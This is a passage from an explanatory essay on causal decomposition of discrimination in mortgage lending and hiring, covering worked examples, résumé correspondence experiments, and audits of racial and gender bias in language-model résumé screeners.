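The adjustments could also hide discrimination. If loan officers give White applicants more help in documenting their income, Black applicants will look more indebted on paper, and the comparison will count the unequal help as a difference in risk. Bhutta and colleagues checked this against a survey of borrowers and found no sign that lenders understated minority buyers' incomes more often. But they found that lenders gave minority borrowers worse service and often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or trouble verifying information. Some of that trouble may come from officers giving minority applicants less help. The data also leave out people who withdrew or never finished an application.

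Estimates of the direct effect depend on which mediators the analyst has measured, because the direct effect includes the influence of any that were left out. Bhutta and colleagues cite earlier estimates of seven to ten points from studies that lacked credit scores. The federal government withholds those scores from the public version of the records, which probably explains much of why journalists found a larger gap. The Markup, a news site, held 17 factors constant in more than two million conventional applications from 2019. Lenders were 40% more likely to refuse Latino applicants than similar White ones, according to the excerpt published by the consumer group Public Citizen. The one-point gap in the confidential data would make refusal roughly an eighth more likely.

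*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applies an explicit causal graph to 89,465 applications in New York State from 2022. It estimates a total effect of 7.9 points, of which 6.1 run through financial characteristics and 1.9 are direct (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6). Rajamanickam argues that the method works despite hidden factors, such as inherited wealth, that influence both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision, but his proof doesn't support this. One step replaces the effect of setting someone's finances with the association observed in the data, and the two are equal only if there are no such hidden factors. His graph also includes credit score, a field missing from the public records. The 1.9 points are best read as another adjusted gap, which happens to be close to the two points in the confidential data.

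When software can read an applicant's race, race can again affect the decision directly. Donald Bowen and three colleagues gave language models real loan applications in which they had changed only the stated race and the credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones, according to their abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. Because the experimenters changed the race themselves, a missing credit score can't explain the result.

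### Do income and credit score deserve to count as explanations?

Most of the nine-point gap therefore runs through financial characteristics, and whether that part counts as discrimination depends on how those characteristics are labelled. Lenders have a strong case for calling them explaining variables. Income and credit history help to predict who will repay, the lender did not set anyone's wages, and a family can lose its home over a loan it cannot afford. When Bhutta and colleagues wrote, a lender could defend a stricter standard as a business necessity under US law if it reduced defaults. They found that stricter lenders did generally have better-performing loans.

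The case against is that these characteristics may themselves result from discrimination. Even Zhang and colleagues, who accept income as an explanation, describe the disadvantaged groups as "under-paid", which suggests that discrimination by someone other than the lender lowered their income. Bhutta and colleagues note that a worker who loses a job through discrimination may miss payments and end up with a lower credit score. They limit their study to whether lenders add to such harms. A lender who scores everyone by the same rule may add no harm and still pass on the earlier harm.

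Credit measures also reflect their designers' choices. In 2018, during the period that Bhutta and colleagues studied, the most widely used mortgage software did not count a record of paying rent on time. Fannie Mae, which runs the software, added rent later. If more Black applicants than White applicants were renters, the omission would have widened the gap without any mention of race. An auditor who labels credit history as explaining accepts all such choices.

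A path can also be partly justified, but the path-specific method labels each path entirely fair or unfair. Lender A adds 50 points for a high income. If the difference in repayment justifies only 30, then 9 points of its 15-point total effect are justified and 6 are not, but the method must count either all 15 or none. A similar problem arises in the mortgage market. The government bears most of the credit risk on the loans it backs, and Bhutta and colleagues suggest that lenders who set stricter standards than the software may not be entirely justified. Credit score might then be a good reason for refusal at the software's cut-off and a poor one 20 points above it.

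Bhutta and colleagues conclude that enforcing fair lending laws more vigorously can do little to narrow the gap, and that better credit data or help improving applicants' finances might do more. That follows if lenders can be held responsible for only the two points. A government trying to narrow the difference in home ownership would still need to know about the other seven points, because a refusal leaves a family without a mortgage, whatever led to it.

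## Hiring: how a total effect of zero can hide discrimination

The three lenders each had a gap that an auditor could notice, but an employer can discriminate even when the total effect is zero. Women's better qualifications can offset a penalty against them, or the employer can favour some women and penalise others. The total effect also leaves out any gap that comes from a confounder, even if the employer hires nobody from one group.

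### Better qualifications can hide a penalty

Suppose a care agency prefers applicants with a carer's licence, which 80% of female applicants and 30% of male applicants hold. The agency sets the chance of a job offer at 0.3 + 0.4 × licence − 0.2 × woman, where each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a licence | 30% | 80% |
| Hiring rate with a licence | 70% | 50% |
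| Hiring rate without a licence | 30% | 10% |
| Overall hiring rate | 42% | 42% |

The agency hires the same share of women and men, but a woman is 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than a man with the same licence status. With men as the reference group, the direct effect of being a woman is therefore −20 points. The indirect effect is +20 points, because women are 50 points more likely to hold a licence and a licence raises the chance of being hired by 40 points. The total effect is zero, and so is the raw gap in hiring rates, since there is no confounder. The agency therefore passes the four-fifths test with a ratio of 100%.

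An auditor with the licence records could find the penalty by comparing men and women with the same licence status. Without those records, the auditor could send the agency pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, as researchers have done with real employers.

If the agency dropped the penalty, it would hire 62% of the women and still 42% of the men. The total effect would rise to 20 percentage points, and the agency would fail the four-fifths test because the men's rate would be 68% of the women's. An auditor who relied on either measure would clear the agency while it penalised women and investigate it after it stopped.

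Some people would say the total effect gets this case right. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) defines a decision as fair when the total effect is zero. Its category "fairness through supremacism" covers decisions on which the protected attribute has a negative direct effect, as it does at the agency. "Fairness through affirmative action" covers those with a positive direct effect, as when an employer adds 20 points for women because men hold most of the licences.

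This definition suits someone who cares only about each sex's share of the jobs. But it treats an employer who makes up for women's disadvantage the same as one who takes away an advantage women have earned. Every woman who applies to the agency has worse odds than a man with the same licence status, which is disparate treatment even though the total effect is zero.

### Why two negative effects can cancel

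In a simulation with 5,000 samples, Zhang and Bareinboim estimated a total effect of −0.006, a direct effect of −0.81 and a reverse indirect effect of about −0.80, where −1 would mean a fall from certain hiring to certain rejection. The two large negative effects almost cancel because, as at the warehouse, the total is the direct effect minus the reverse indirect effect: −0.81 − (−0.80) ≈ −0.01.

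The model behind the simulation shows what this means. Its equations reduce to a simple rule: the employer hires people 90% of the time if their mediator has the same value as their attribute, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The mediator always copies the attribute, so everybody's chance is 90%. Moving a person from x0 to x1 takes two steps:

1. The employer treats the person as x1, but the mediator stays as it was under x0. The two no longer match, and the chance falls from 90% to 10%. This is the direct effect, −80 points.
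2. The mediator changes to its value under x1. The two match again, and the chance returns to 90%.

The second step is a gain of 80 points. The reverse indirect effect measures this step backwards, from 90% to 10%, so it is −80, and subtracting it adds 80 points. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), an audit of AI résumé screeners, measures the step forwards. Its indirect effect would be +80 here, and its direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. Readers comparing two papers therefore need to check which way each one measures the indirect effect before interpreting its sign.

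A real employer would behave like the simulated one if it expected men and women to dress according to a stereotype and turned away most people who didn't. In the simulation everyone conforms, so nobody loses a job because of the rule. If everyone who applied to a real company conformed too, its records would contain no mismatched applicants from whom to estimate the penalty. Zhang and Bareinboim could measure it because they could randomise within their own model. They conclude that the absence of a gap does not indicate that discrimination is absent, and the simulation does prove that an employer can use a protected attribute heavily without producing a total effect. The care agency illustrates the harm better, because women lose jobs through its penalty.

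### Losses for some people can cancel gains for others

Plečko and Bareinboim describe an invented start-up that hires on sex, age and whether the applicant has a PhD. Three in ten applicants have one, regardless of sex, and it adds about 17 points to the chance of being hired. The start-up also adds 20 points for young men and for older women, but nothing for young women or older men. These are the hiring rates, averaged over people with and without PhDs:

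| | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 25% | 5% |
| Women | 5% | 25% |

Young women are 20 percentage points less likely to get the job than young men, and older men are 20 points less likely to get it than older women. Half of the applicants are young. If all the applicants were men, the start-up would hire 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15% of them. If they were all women, it would also hire 15%, so the total effect of sex is zero. Sex has no influence on who has a PhD, so there is no indirect effect, and the average direct effect is zero as well.

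Splitting the total into direct and indirect effects exposed the care agency's penalty, but it reveals nothing here. The auditor has to calculate the direct effect separately for each age group, because the overall figure is an average of the two:

direct effect of being a man = 0.5 × (+20) + 0.5 × (−20) = 0

The average effect can be zero even when the effects within age groups are not, but if the effect is zero in every age group, the average must be zero too. For this reason, Plečko and Bareinboim call the age-specific measure "more powerful" than the average. The same problem arose at Berkeley, where the direct effect was near zero although department A favoured women and departments C and E favoured men.

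Calculating the effect for women alone reveals only part of the discrimination. In the start-up's model, about 59% of the women are young, so treating all the women as men would raise their hiring rate by 0.59 × 20 − 0.41 × 20 = 3.6 points. Plečko and Bareinboim rightly take this as proof of direct discrimination, but it does not show that women do worse than men. The start-up hires about 13% of each, and treating all the men as women would also raise their hiring rate by 3.6 points, because about 59% of the men are older.

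Measuring discrimination within subgroups has its own problems. If only 20 young men and 20 young women applied, the start-up would typically hire five of the men and one of the women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A defendant can also choose the subgroup that best supports its case. In a second version of the example, the start-up adds ten points for men with less than 20 years of education and nothing for women, which gives an average direct effect of 9.2 points. The company replies that it is mostly concerned with highly educated people. The effect among them is zero, but nearly all the female applicants have less education and are still at a disadvantage.

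Some cancellations don't show up in the total effect, no matter how finely the auditor divides people up. *Path-specific harm decomposition* contains an example in which the total effect is zero for every individual. In hiring terms, half of the women would have got the job as men, would lose it if the employer treated them as women, and would regain it through the qualifications they acquired as women. The other half would not have got the job as men, would gain it if the employer treated them as women, and would lose it again through the qualifications they acquired as women. The direct route harms the first half and the indirect route harms the second, but the average effect along each route is zero because each route helps the half it doesn't harm. Even a randomised experiment can give only upper and lower limits for the share of people harmed along each route.

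### A complete gap with a total effect of zero

In Zhang and Bareinboim's religion example, half of the people are highly educated non-believers, and the other half are believers who are not highly educated. The firm hires all the highly educated applicants and nobody else, so it hires every non-believer and no believers. The raw gap, with non-believers as the reference group, is therefore −100 points. (Zhang and Bareinboim also print it with a plus sign, but their model gives a minus.) The total effect of belief is still zero, because education is a confounder and would stay the same if people's beliefs changed.

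In the story, a rejected applicant sues and an expert witness runs the standard causal tests. In Zhang and Bareinboim's simulation of the case, the total effect is −0.014, the direct effect is 0.015 and the indirect effect is 0.02, all close enough to zero to be due to chance. The witness therefore can't explain the gap with these tests, even though it is the largest possible.

The causal explanation formula, which Zhang and Bareinboim derive in the same paper, accounts for the whole gap. The derivation starts by asking how the reference group would fare if its members had the other value of the attribute and everything that followed from it, but kept their own confounders. Call this rate h. Adding and subtracting h splits the raw gap in two:

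P(y | x1) − P(y | x0) = [h − P(y | x0)] − [h − P(y | x1)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the attribute for the reference group, which divides into a direct and an indirect effect in the usual way. The second bracket compares the two groups when both have the value x1. Any difference that remains must come from confounders, so this is the spurious effect. Putting the pieces together:

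raw gap = direct effect (x0 to x1) − indirect effect (x1 to x0) − spurious effect (x1 to x0)

Here the direct and indirect effects are averages over the reference group, not everybody. In the religion example, the firm would still hire all the non-believers if they became believers, so h is 100%. The direct and indirect effects are both zero, the spurious effect is 100 − 0 = 100 points, and the raw gap is 0 − 0 − 100 = −100 points.

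In the start-up example, the measured effect of sex depends on which applicants the analyst averages over. The raw gap is zero, and averaging over all applicants gives a total effect of zero and a spurious part of zero. With women as the reference group, the formula gives no indirect effect, and a direct effect of 3.6 points cancels a spurious effect of the same size. Only the second calculation shows that the start-up uses sex in its decisions.

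If the graph has no hidden confounders, an analyst can estimate all three effects from ordinary records. Write R(a, b, c) for the hiring rate when the employer treats people as group a, their mediators follow the pattern of group b, and their confounders are those of group c:

R(a, b, c) = sum over z and w of P(y | a, w, z) × P(w | b, z) × P(z | c)

For the change from x0 to x1, among people in group x, the effects are:

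- Direct: R(x1, x0, x) − R(x0, x0, x)
- Indirect: R(x0, x1, x) − R(x0, x0, x)
- Spurious: R(x0, x0, x1) − R(x0, x0, x0)

Each effect comes from changing one of the three inputs: the employer's response to the attribute, the mediators, or the mix of confounders. Swapping x0 and x1 gives the reverse effects. In linear models, the three effects add up to the raw gap.

Zhang and Bareinboim also use the formula to compare remedies. In another simulation with a raw gap of 35 points, removing the direct effect would reduce the gap to 28 points, removing the indirect effect to 31, and removing the spurious effect to 12. An auditor who looked only at effects of the attribute would miss about two-thirds of the gap. Later work, including *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), applies the three-way split to criminal risk scores.

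### Is the religious gap discrimination?

The argument that the firm did not discriminate is that religious belief made no difference to whether anyone was hired. A believer who gave up her faith would still lack the education the firm wants, and an educated person who found faith would still get the job. Zhang and Bareinboim stipulate that education is critical to the business and that the firm may legitimately use it. On these assumptions, the total effect of zero is correct as a measure of discrimination, and the raw gap is misleading.

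The argument for yes is that disparate impact does not require belief to cause the rejection. A neutral rule that shuts out one group needs a justification, and this rule shuts out every believer. The firm might have a good justification if it employs research chemists and a poor one if it employs night cleaners, but the total effect would be zero either way. It would also be zero if the managers had chosen the education requirement to keep believers out, which would be deliberate discrimination.

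The yes answer seems stronger as a starting point, because the gap needs a justification and the total effect doesn't help us judge whether the firm has one. The firm's account of itself would also be hard to check. No educated believers exist in the example, so a firm that hired only non-believers and ignored education would have identical hiring records. We know that the total effect is zero only because Zhang and Bareinboim invented the firm and specified its hiring rule.

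The result also depends on the direction of the arrow between education and belief. If belief came first and schools turned believers' children away, education would be a mediator instead of a confounder, and the total effect of belief would be −100 points, even though the firm's rule and records would be the same.

### How often effects cancel in practice

Exact cancellation is very unlikely to happen by accident. If the indirect effect is +20 points, only a direct effect of exactly −20 will cancel it. *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) proves that such coincidences have probability zero when the effects along different arrows take independent random values from a continuous range.

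Researchers who use software to infer causal graphs from data rely on this result, and call the assumption that effects don't cancel "faithfulness". The classic exception, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) attributes to Germund Hesslow, is the contraceptive pill. The pill can cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too, so the two effects could cancel. Such cancellation can lead the software to infer the wrong graph. At the care agency, sex and hiring are unrelated overall but related among people with the same licence status. The same pattern would appear if sex had no effect on hiring, and sex and hiring both influenced who held a licence. An auditor can reject that graph because applicants got their licences before the agency made its decision, but the software may not have that information.

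Near cancellation is much more common than exact cancellation. Audits use finite samples, in which a small effect can look like none, as *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) notes. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) gives bounds on how much of the range of possible effects comes close to cancelling. Suppose an employer's indirect effect raises women's hiring rate by 15 percentage points, and its direct effect is equally likely to be anything from −20 to +20 points. The total will fall within 5 points of zero a quarter of the time, and in each of those cases the direct effect lowers women's hiring rate by at least 10 points. An audit of 500 men and 500 women, about 42% of whom are hired, has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it could not reliably distinguish these totals from zero.

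Evidence from real systems is thin. Yu and colleagues gave résumés based on US population statistics to eight AI models and separated the effect of qualifications from that of names and addresses. They found five patterns of discrimination that overall measures fail to capture. Outside hiring, *The complex relationship between the digital divide, social capital, and mental health* reports that the digital divide had no significant total effect on older adults' mental health, and attributes this to direct and indirect effects in opposite directions. Statisticians call this pattern inconsistent mediation or suppression. The study's evidence for it is weak, because even the strongest estimates of the direct effects fell just short of statistical significance.

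The mathematical result also assumes that effects are independent, but an employer can break that assumption by adjusting its decisions until it hires men and women at equal rates. The direct effect then cancels all the others by design. Zhang and Bareinboim discuss a benign version, in which an employer gives a disadvantaged group a direct advantage to close a gap left by other routes. They count such a policy as "narrowly tailored", a term from US affirmative action law, as long as the advantage is no larger than the gap. If the advantage is as large as the gap, the raw difference in hiring rates is zero. Managers who think they are hiring too many women could also produce a raw difference of zero by penalising them.

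Partial cancellation is the more common danger because it only requires the direct and indirect effects to point in opposite directions, whereas exact cancellation requires coincidence or planning. If 65% of the women who applied to the care agency had licences instead of 80%, the agency would hire 36% of them and 42% of the men. The total effect would be −6 points, and the agency would pass the four-fifths test with a ratio of 86%. An auditor might report a modest gap and estimate that the agency had wrongly turned away 6 of every 100 women who applied. Without the penalty, the agency would have hired 56 of them, so it wrongly turned away 20. If 95% of the women had licences, the total effect would be +6 points, and the agency would appear to favour women.

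## Résumé tests on employers and language models: what changing a name measures

The matched applications that could have exposed the care agency's penalty are an example of a correspondence experiment. Researchers invent job applicants, write comparable résumés for them, assign the names at random and count how often employers reply. Because the assignment is random, any difference in replies that is too large to be luck must come from the names. Social scientists widely regard such tests as a gold standard for detecting discrimination, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025).

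### Two experiments on American employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran the best-known résumé test in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and they knew the purpose of the study. Paper résumés avoid both problems.

Bertrand and Mullainathan altered real résumés from job sites, sorted them into stronger and weaker ones, and usually sent two of each to an employer. One strong and one weak résumé carried Black-sounding names such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other two carried White-sounding names such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The researchers chose the first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked with people in Chicago that they suggested the intended race. They sent 4,870 résumés in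 response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. This 50% difference was about the same as the increase in callbacks from eight more years of experience. Most employers called nobody, but among the rest, those who favoured the White names outnumbered those who favoured the Black names by more than two to one.

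Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications, up to eight per job, for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. The companies replied to 25.1% of the White-named applications and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. This gap of about two points is not far from the 3.2 points in Boston and Chicago, but it is only 9% of the Black reply rate, because the large companies replied to a share of applications nearly three times as large.

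The gap varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues flagged 23 as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method in which about one in twenty flagged companies should be false positives. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. For sex, the average gap was too small to distinguish from zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, with a typical spread of 2.7 points. These opposing gaps cancelled in the average, as in the start-up example, but on a national scale. The data were too noisy to identify most of these companies. Only one, a clothing retailer, could be shown to disfavour men, and none could be shown to disfavour women.

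### Where the experiment sits on the causal graph

A correspondence experiment changes the name an employer reads on a résumé, and therefore the race the employer perceives, at one decision. It doesn't change anyone's race. Mediators such as education and experience still appear on the résumés, but the experimenters give both groups the same mix of them. In Boston and Chicago, 72% of the résumés with White names and 72% of those with Black names listed a college degree.

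What the experiment estimates is:

name effect = sum over w of [P(y | x1, w) − P(y | x0, w)] × P*(w)

Here w is the content of a résumé and P*(w) is how common that content is in the experimenters' pile. The natural direct effect has the same form but weights each résumé by how common it is among real applicants in the reference group. If the racial gap were the same for every résumé, the weights would make no difference. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the gap was 4.1 points for strong résumés and 2.3 for weak ones. Their overall gap of 3.2 points is the average for a pile half strong and half weak, and it would have been about 2.8 if three-quarters of the résumés had been weak. The experiment therefore measures something close to the direct effect in the real market.

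A résumé experiment does not measure the total effect of race, because it gives the invented applicants equal experience. If earlier employers turned Black workers away and left them with less experience, the total effect includes the callbacks they lose today as a result, but the experiment leaves those out. At the care agency, the experiment would show an effect of −20 points, although the total effect is zero.

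The result also covers only one stage of hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not observe job offers or wages, and they tested only newspaper advertisements, which are one of several ways to find work. Kline and colleagues warn that such a test may miss bias that appears later in hiring or among applicants with other levels of qualification.

A name can also suggest more than race, such as the social class of the applicant's parents. Bertrand and Mullainathan accept that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how a name sounds. Kline and colleagues could not detect any difference in how well first names did within the same race and sex, which suggests that employers were mainly responding to race and sex. Some employers may have used race as a guide to productivity without feeling any dislike. Kline and colleagues count that as disparate treatment too, since US law forbids it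 whatever the motive.

### Can anyone set a person's race?

The total effect requires changing a person's race and everything that follows from it, not just the name. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin expressed their doubts about such changes in the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, traces to a 1986 article by Holland. On this view, a cause must be something that an experimenter could at least in principle impose. Holland excluded attributes such as race because, to change one, a person must change "and no longer be the same unit" (quoted in Kohler-Hausmann 2019, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*).

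Suppose 60% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants come from wealthy families, family wealth adds 20 points to the chance of a job, and employers lower Black applicants' chances by a further 2 points. If a Black applicant had been born White into the same family, her chance would rise by 2 points. If her family had been White for generations, with the same likelihood of being wealthy as other White families, her chance would rise by an average of 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 points. Wealth is a confounder in the first case and a mediator in the second. The records are identical in both cases, so the analyst cannot determine from any amount of data which total effect is the right one. *Causal agnosticism about race* recommends modesty about what race causes because of problems in choosing variables.

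Pearl replies to Holland that a model can represent an intervention that nobody is able to carry out. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't settle the question of family wealth, because the calculation starts from a causal graph and whoever draws the graph has already answered that question. *Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) argues that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause.

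Other replies change what the experimenter manipulates. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes a proposal by Greiner and Rubin to treat the decision-maker's perception of race, which a résumé test varies, as the cause. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen 2025) divides race into components, such as skin colour, that researchers can study separately. Both proposals give experiments something definite to measure, but neither shows that race as a whole has a well-defined total effect.

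VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, defend a causal reading of racial gaps that needs no intervention on race. They propose intervening on a mediator and asking how much of the gap would remain. At the warehouse, a training scheme that gave women forklift licences at the men's rate would cut the hiring gap from 28 points to 16. The remainder is the same size as the direct effect, but the hypothetical change is now one the firm could pay for. The reading depends on when the intervention happens. Equalising childhood income would also change schooling and later earnings, so the remaining gap would mean something different from the gap left after equalising adult income. The approach also does not show that sex caused the remaining 16 points.

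Kohler-Hausmann's objection also covers name tests. She accepts that researchers can vary the signs of race, but denies that this isolates the effect of race itself. She holds that institutions such as slavery and segregation created racial categories, and that these categories shape how people interpret everything else about a person. If so, two applicants with the same credentials but different names are not the same in all other respects. She also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and condemns, so measuring an effect can't establish discrimination without an argument about what is fair.

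Bertrand and Mullainathan's data give her some support. A stronger résumé brought 2.3 more callbacks per hundred applications for White names but only 0.5 more for Black names, an increase small enough to be chance. Employers seem to have read the same credentials differently depending on the name. But the experiment uncovered this difference, and the law on disparate treatment is meant to catch employers who discount a Black applicant's experience.

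Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) extends the criticism to causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means that an analyst can alter the mechanism behind one arrow without changing the others. In their example, a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass. Under modularity, sending every Catholic to Saturday services at a synagogue instead would leave Catholicism and all its other effects intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd because the Mass is part of what makes the religion what it is. They compare it to removing a hydrogen atom from water, which leaves a different substance.

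Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about Berkeley admissions. They hold that men's greater tendency to apply to mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man, so an arrow from sex to department wrongly presents that tendency as the effect of a separate trait. If they are right, neither the total effect of sex nor its division into causal paths is meaningful. Phenomenal World (2019) points out that path-specific methods still begin by changing race at the top of a diagram. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would prefer to diagram what makes up a social group and then argue openly about which practices wrong its members.

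Their argument is much weaker against an experiment on a single decision, as they partly concede. They agree that a researcher can easily tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and observe the result. They question what that result shows about Catholicism in general. A rejected applicant wants to know whether this employer treated her application worse because of the name on it, and the experiment can help answer that whatever race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment has serious consequences, since such studies could establish or discredit claims in court. A null result from a name test is more dangerous than a positive one, because it can clear an employer whose rules disadvantage applicants through the rest of the résumé.

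### Swapping names in front of a language model

Kline and colleagues found that reply gaps varied little with which outside company ran an employer's recruitment website, and thought screening software was unlikely to explain the differences between firms. Since then, employers have begun to use language models to read and evaluate résumés. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of bias against Black, female and older applicants.

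In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method of Kline and colleagues to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. Each model received one profile at a time and was told to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. A second test, on 13 of the models, compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs.

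In the table, a positive number means that the model said yes more often to White or male names. The models are a selection.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one to favour White names or male names significantly. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B). Two of those nine results are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given how many models Gao and colleagues tested. The other four models showed no clear racial gap. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, the largest gap on either test.

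Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' later training, meant to make the models behave acceptably, pushed them past neutrality. The pattern among the newer models is consistent across eight developers, but the study included only one model from the older generation and did not test the explanation. Gao and colleagues also write that GPT-3.5-turbo was more biased than real employers, whose gap they put at 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' main estimate of that gap is 2.1 points, which would make the model about as biased as the employers.

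The averages hide many inconsistent decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two members of a pair 3,643 times, or in 15% of pairs. Its net gap implies that it accepted only the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 pairs and only the White-named candidate in about 1,460, even though it had the strongest preference for Black names. Race may not be the reason in every case, since the two names differ in other ways and a model can react to quirks of spelling. But every newer model, including those with an average gap near zero, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, and a small average gap doesn't help an applicant rejected because of her name.

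### How the vacancy changes the result

Gao and colleagues told each model the company, job title, location and date of the vacancy, but not the wording of the advertisement. Real recruiters have that wording, and it can affect models' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on job postings with varied wording. Agentic wording, which stresses qualities such as drive and independence, lowered the models' scores for female candidates. Communal wording, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the penalty.

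Coded wording that hints at who would not fit in lowered non-White candidates' scores much more than agentic wording lowered women's. The effect was between 0.65 and 0.76, compared with 0.31, on a scale where 0 is no difference and 1 is the largest possible. When the models played job seekers instead of recruiters, the same coded wording made the non-White characters less likely to express interest. A name test on submitted applications would miss that loss, much as the Berkeley figures leave out women who never applied.

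These results may overstate what happens with ordinary résumés. The researchers gave the models explicit demographic labels, and experiments with removing them showed that the labels were the main cause of the effect. Few real applicants state their race. Still, the evidence suggests that a model's bias is hard to summarise in one number. Gao and colleagues found that newer models mostly favour women and Black applicants, while a change of wording can make other models disfavour them. The same model may well favour these applicants under one wording and disfavour them under another. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes the effects of an audit's own design as rivalling demographic bias.

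A model that passes a name test may still associate race or sex with competence. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) examined the internal patterns of activity that represent a user's expertise in several open models. Gender, race and social class shifted these patterns even where the models' answers showed no disparity. Altering the patterns directly changed the answers, including in a hiring task. The association harms an applicant only if it affects the decision, but a different prompt could bring it out, and a test of a few thousand answers to one prompt would not detect that.

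### Letting the whole résumé vary

Some audits use résumés that differ in substance as well as name. Gao and colleagues criticise a 2023 study by Veldanda and others, which found no detectable bias by race or sex, for using résumés collected from the internet. The candidates differed in education, experience and skills, so an effect of race would be hard to separate from a difference in quality. The criticism is right if the aim is to find the direct effect, but an employer who wants to know how many Black applicants its software will reject needs résumés that include those differences.

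The résumé audit by Yu and colleagues keeps the groups' real differences in qualifications and tries to measure their effect separately. Name tests can't reveal that effect. Suppose a model adds 1 percentage point to an applicant's chance of acceptance for a Black name, as several in Gao and colleagues' study do, and 30 points for an unbroken work history, which 50% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants have. A name test would show a preference for Black applicants, but the model would accept them 2 points less often than White applicants overall, because the difference in work history lowers their acceptance rate by 3 points and the name raises it by only 1.

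Researchers have also begun to separate the direct and indirect effects behind disparities in text that models generate. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compared the relationship between race and diabetes in the output of Qwen 3.5 27B with the one in a large American health survey. The direct effect of race in the model's output was close to zero. The indirect effect was 6.3 points and ran in the opposite direction from the one in the survey, partly because the model misrepresented how race relates to the mediators. A test that changed only the stated race in a prompt and held everything else fixed would have found almost no disparity.

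The newest methods are designed to remove chosen effects as well as measure them. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, October 2026) considers an analyst who wants to test an employment service on invented job seekers. She gives a model an age and a sex and asks it to write a story that includes the person's education, employment and salary. She wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but accepts differences that arise through education, her explaining variable.

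The method divides each disparity with the three-part formula of Zhang and Bareinboim, once for every characteristic in the story, because each can be an outcome of one variable and a cause of the next. It then works as follows:

1. A language model picks out the variables in the analyst's request.
2. Survey data supply the real relationship between them.
3. The analyst settles on a causal graph, which a language model may propose.
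4. An algorithm adjusts the survey data to remove the effects she objects to.
5. The method draws a person from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story around those facts.

Okanović and colleagues tested this with four models on three American surveys and one artificial population. When they asked for every effect to be removed, the remaining raw gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed the routes through education, a salary gap remained, as it should. Accepting a later mediator is harder. Education influences employment, so an analyst who accepts employment as an explanation of salary can be sure of isolating the permitted routes only if she also accepts education.

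The four models behaved almost identically, but the education, job and salary in each story come from the adjusted survey data, and the language model only writes the prose. The experiment therefore shows that models can stick to the facts they receive, but it is little evidence of whether they would judge a real résumé fairly. The method also needs representative data and a credible causal graph, and Okanović and colleagues warn that experts may have to correct a graph that a language model proposes. An employer could copy the part that matters most for hiring, which is to decide in advance which causal paths it is prepared to defend and then measure the others separately.

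## COMPAS risk scores: dividing a racial gap in predicted reoffending

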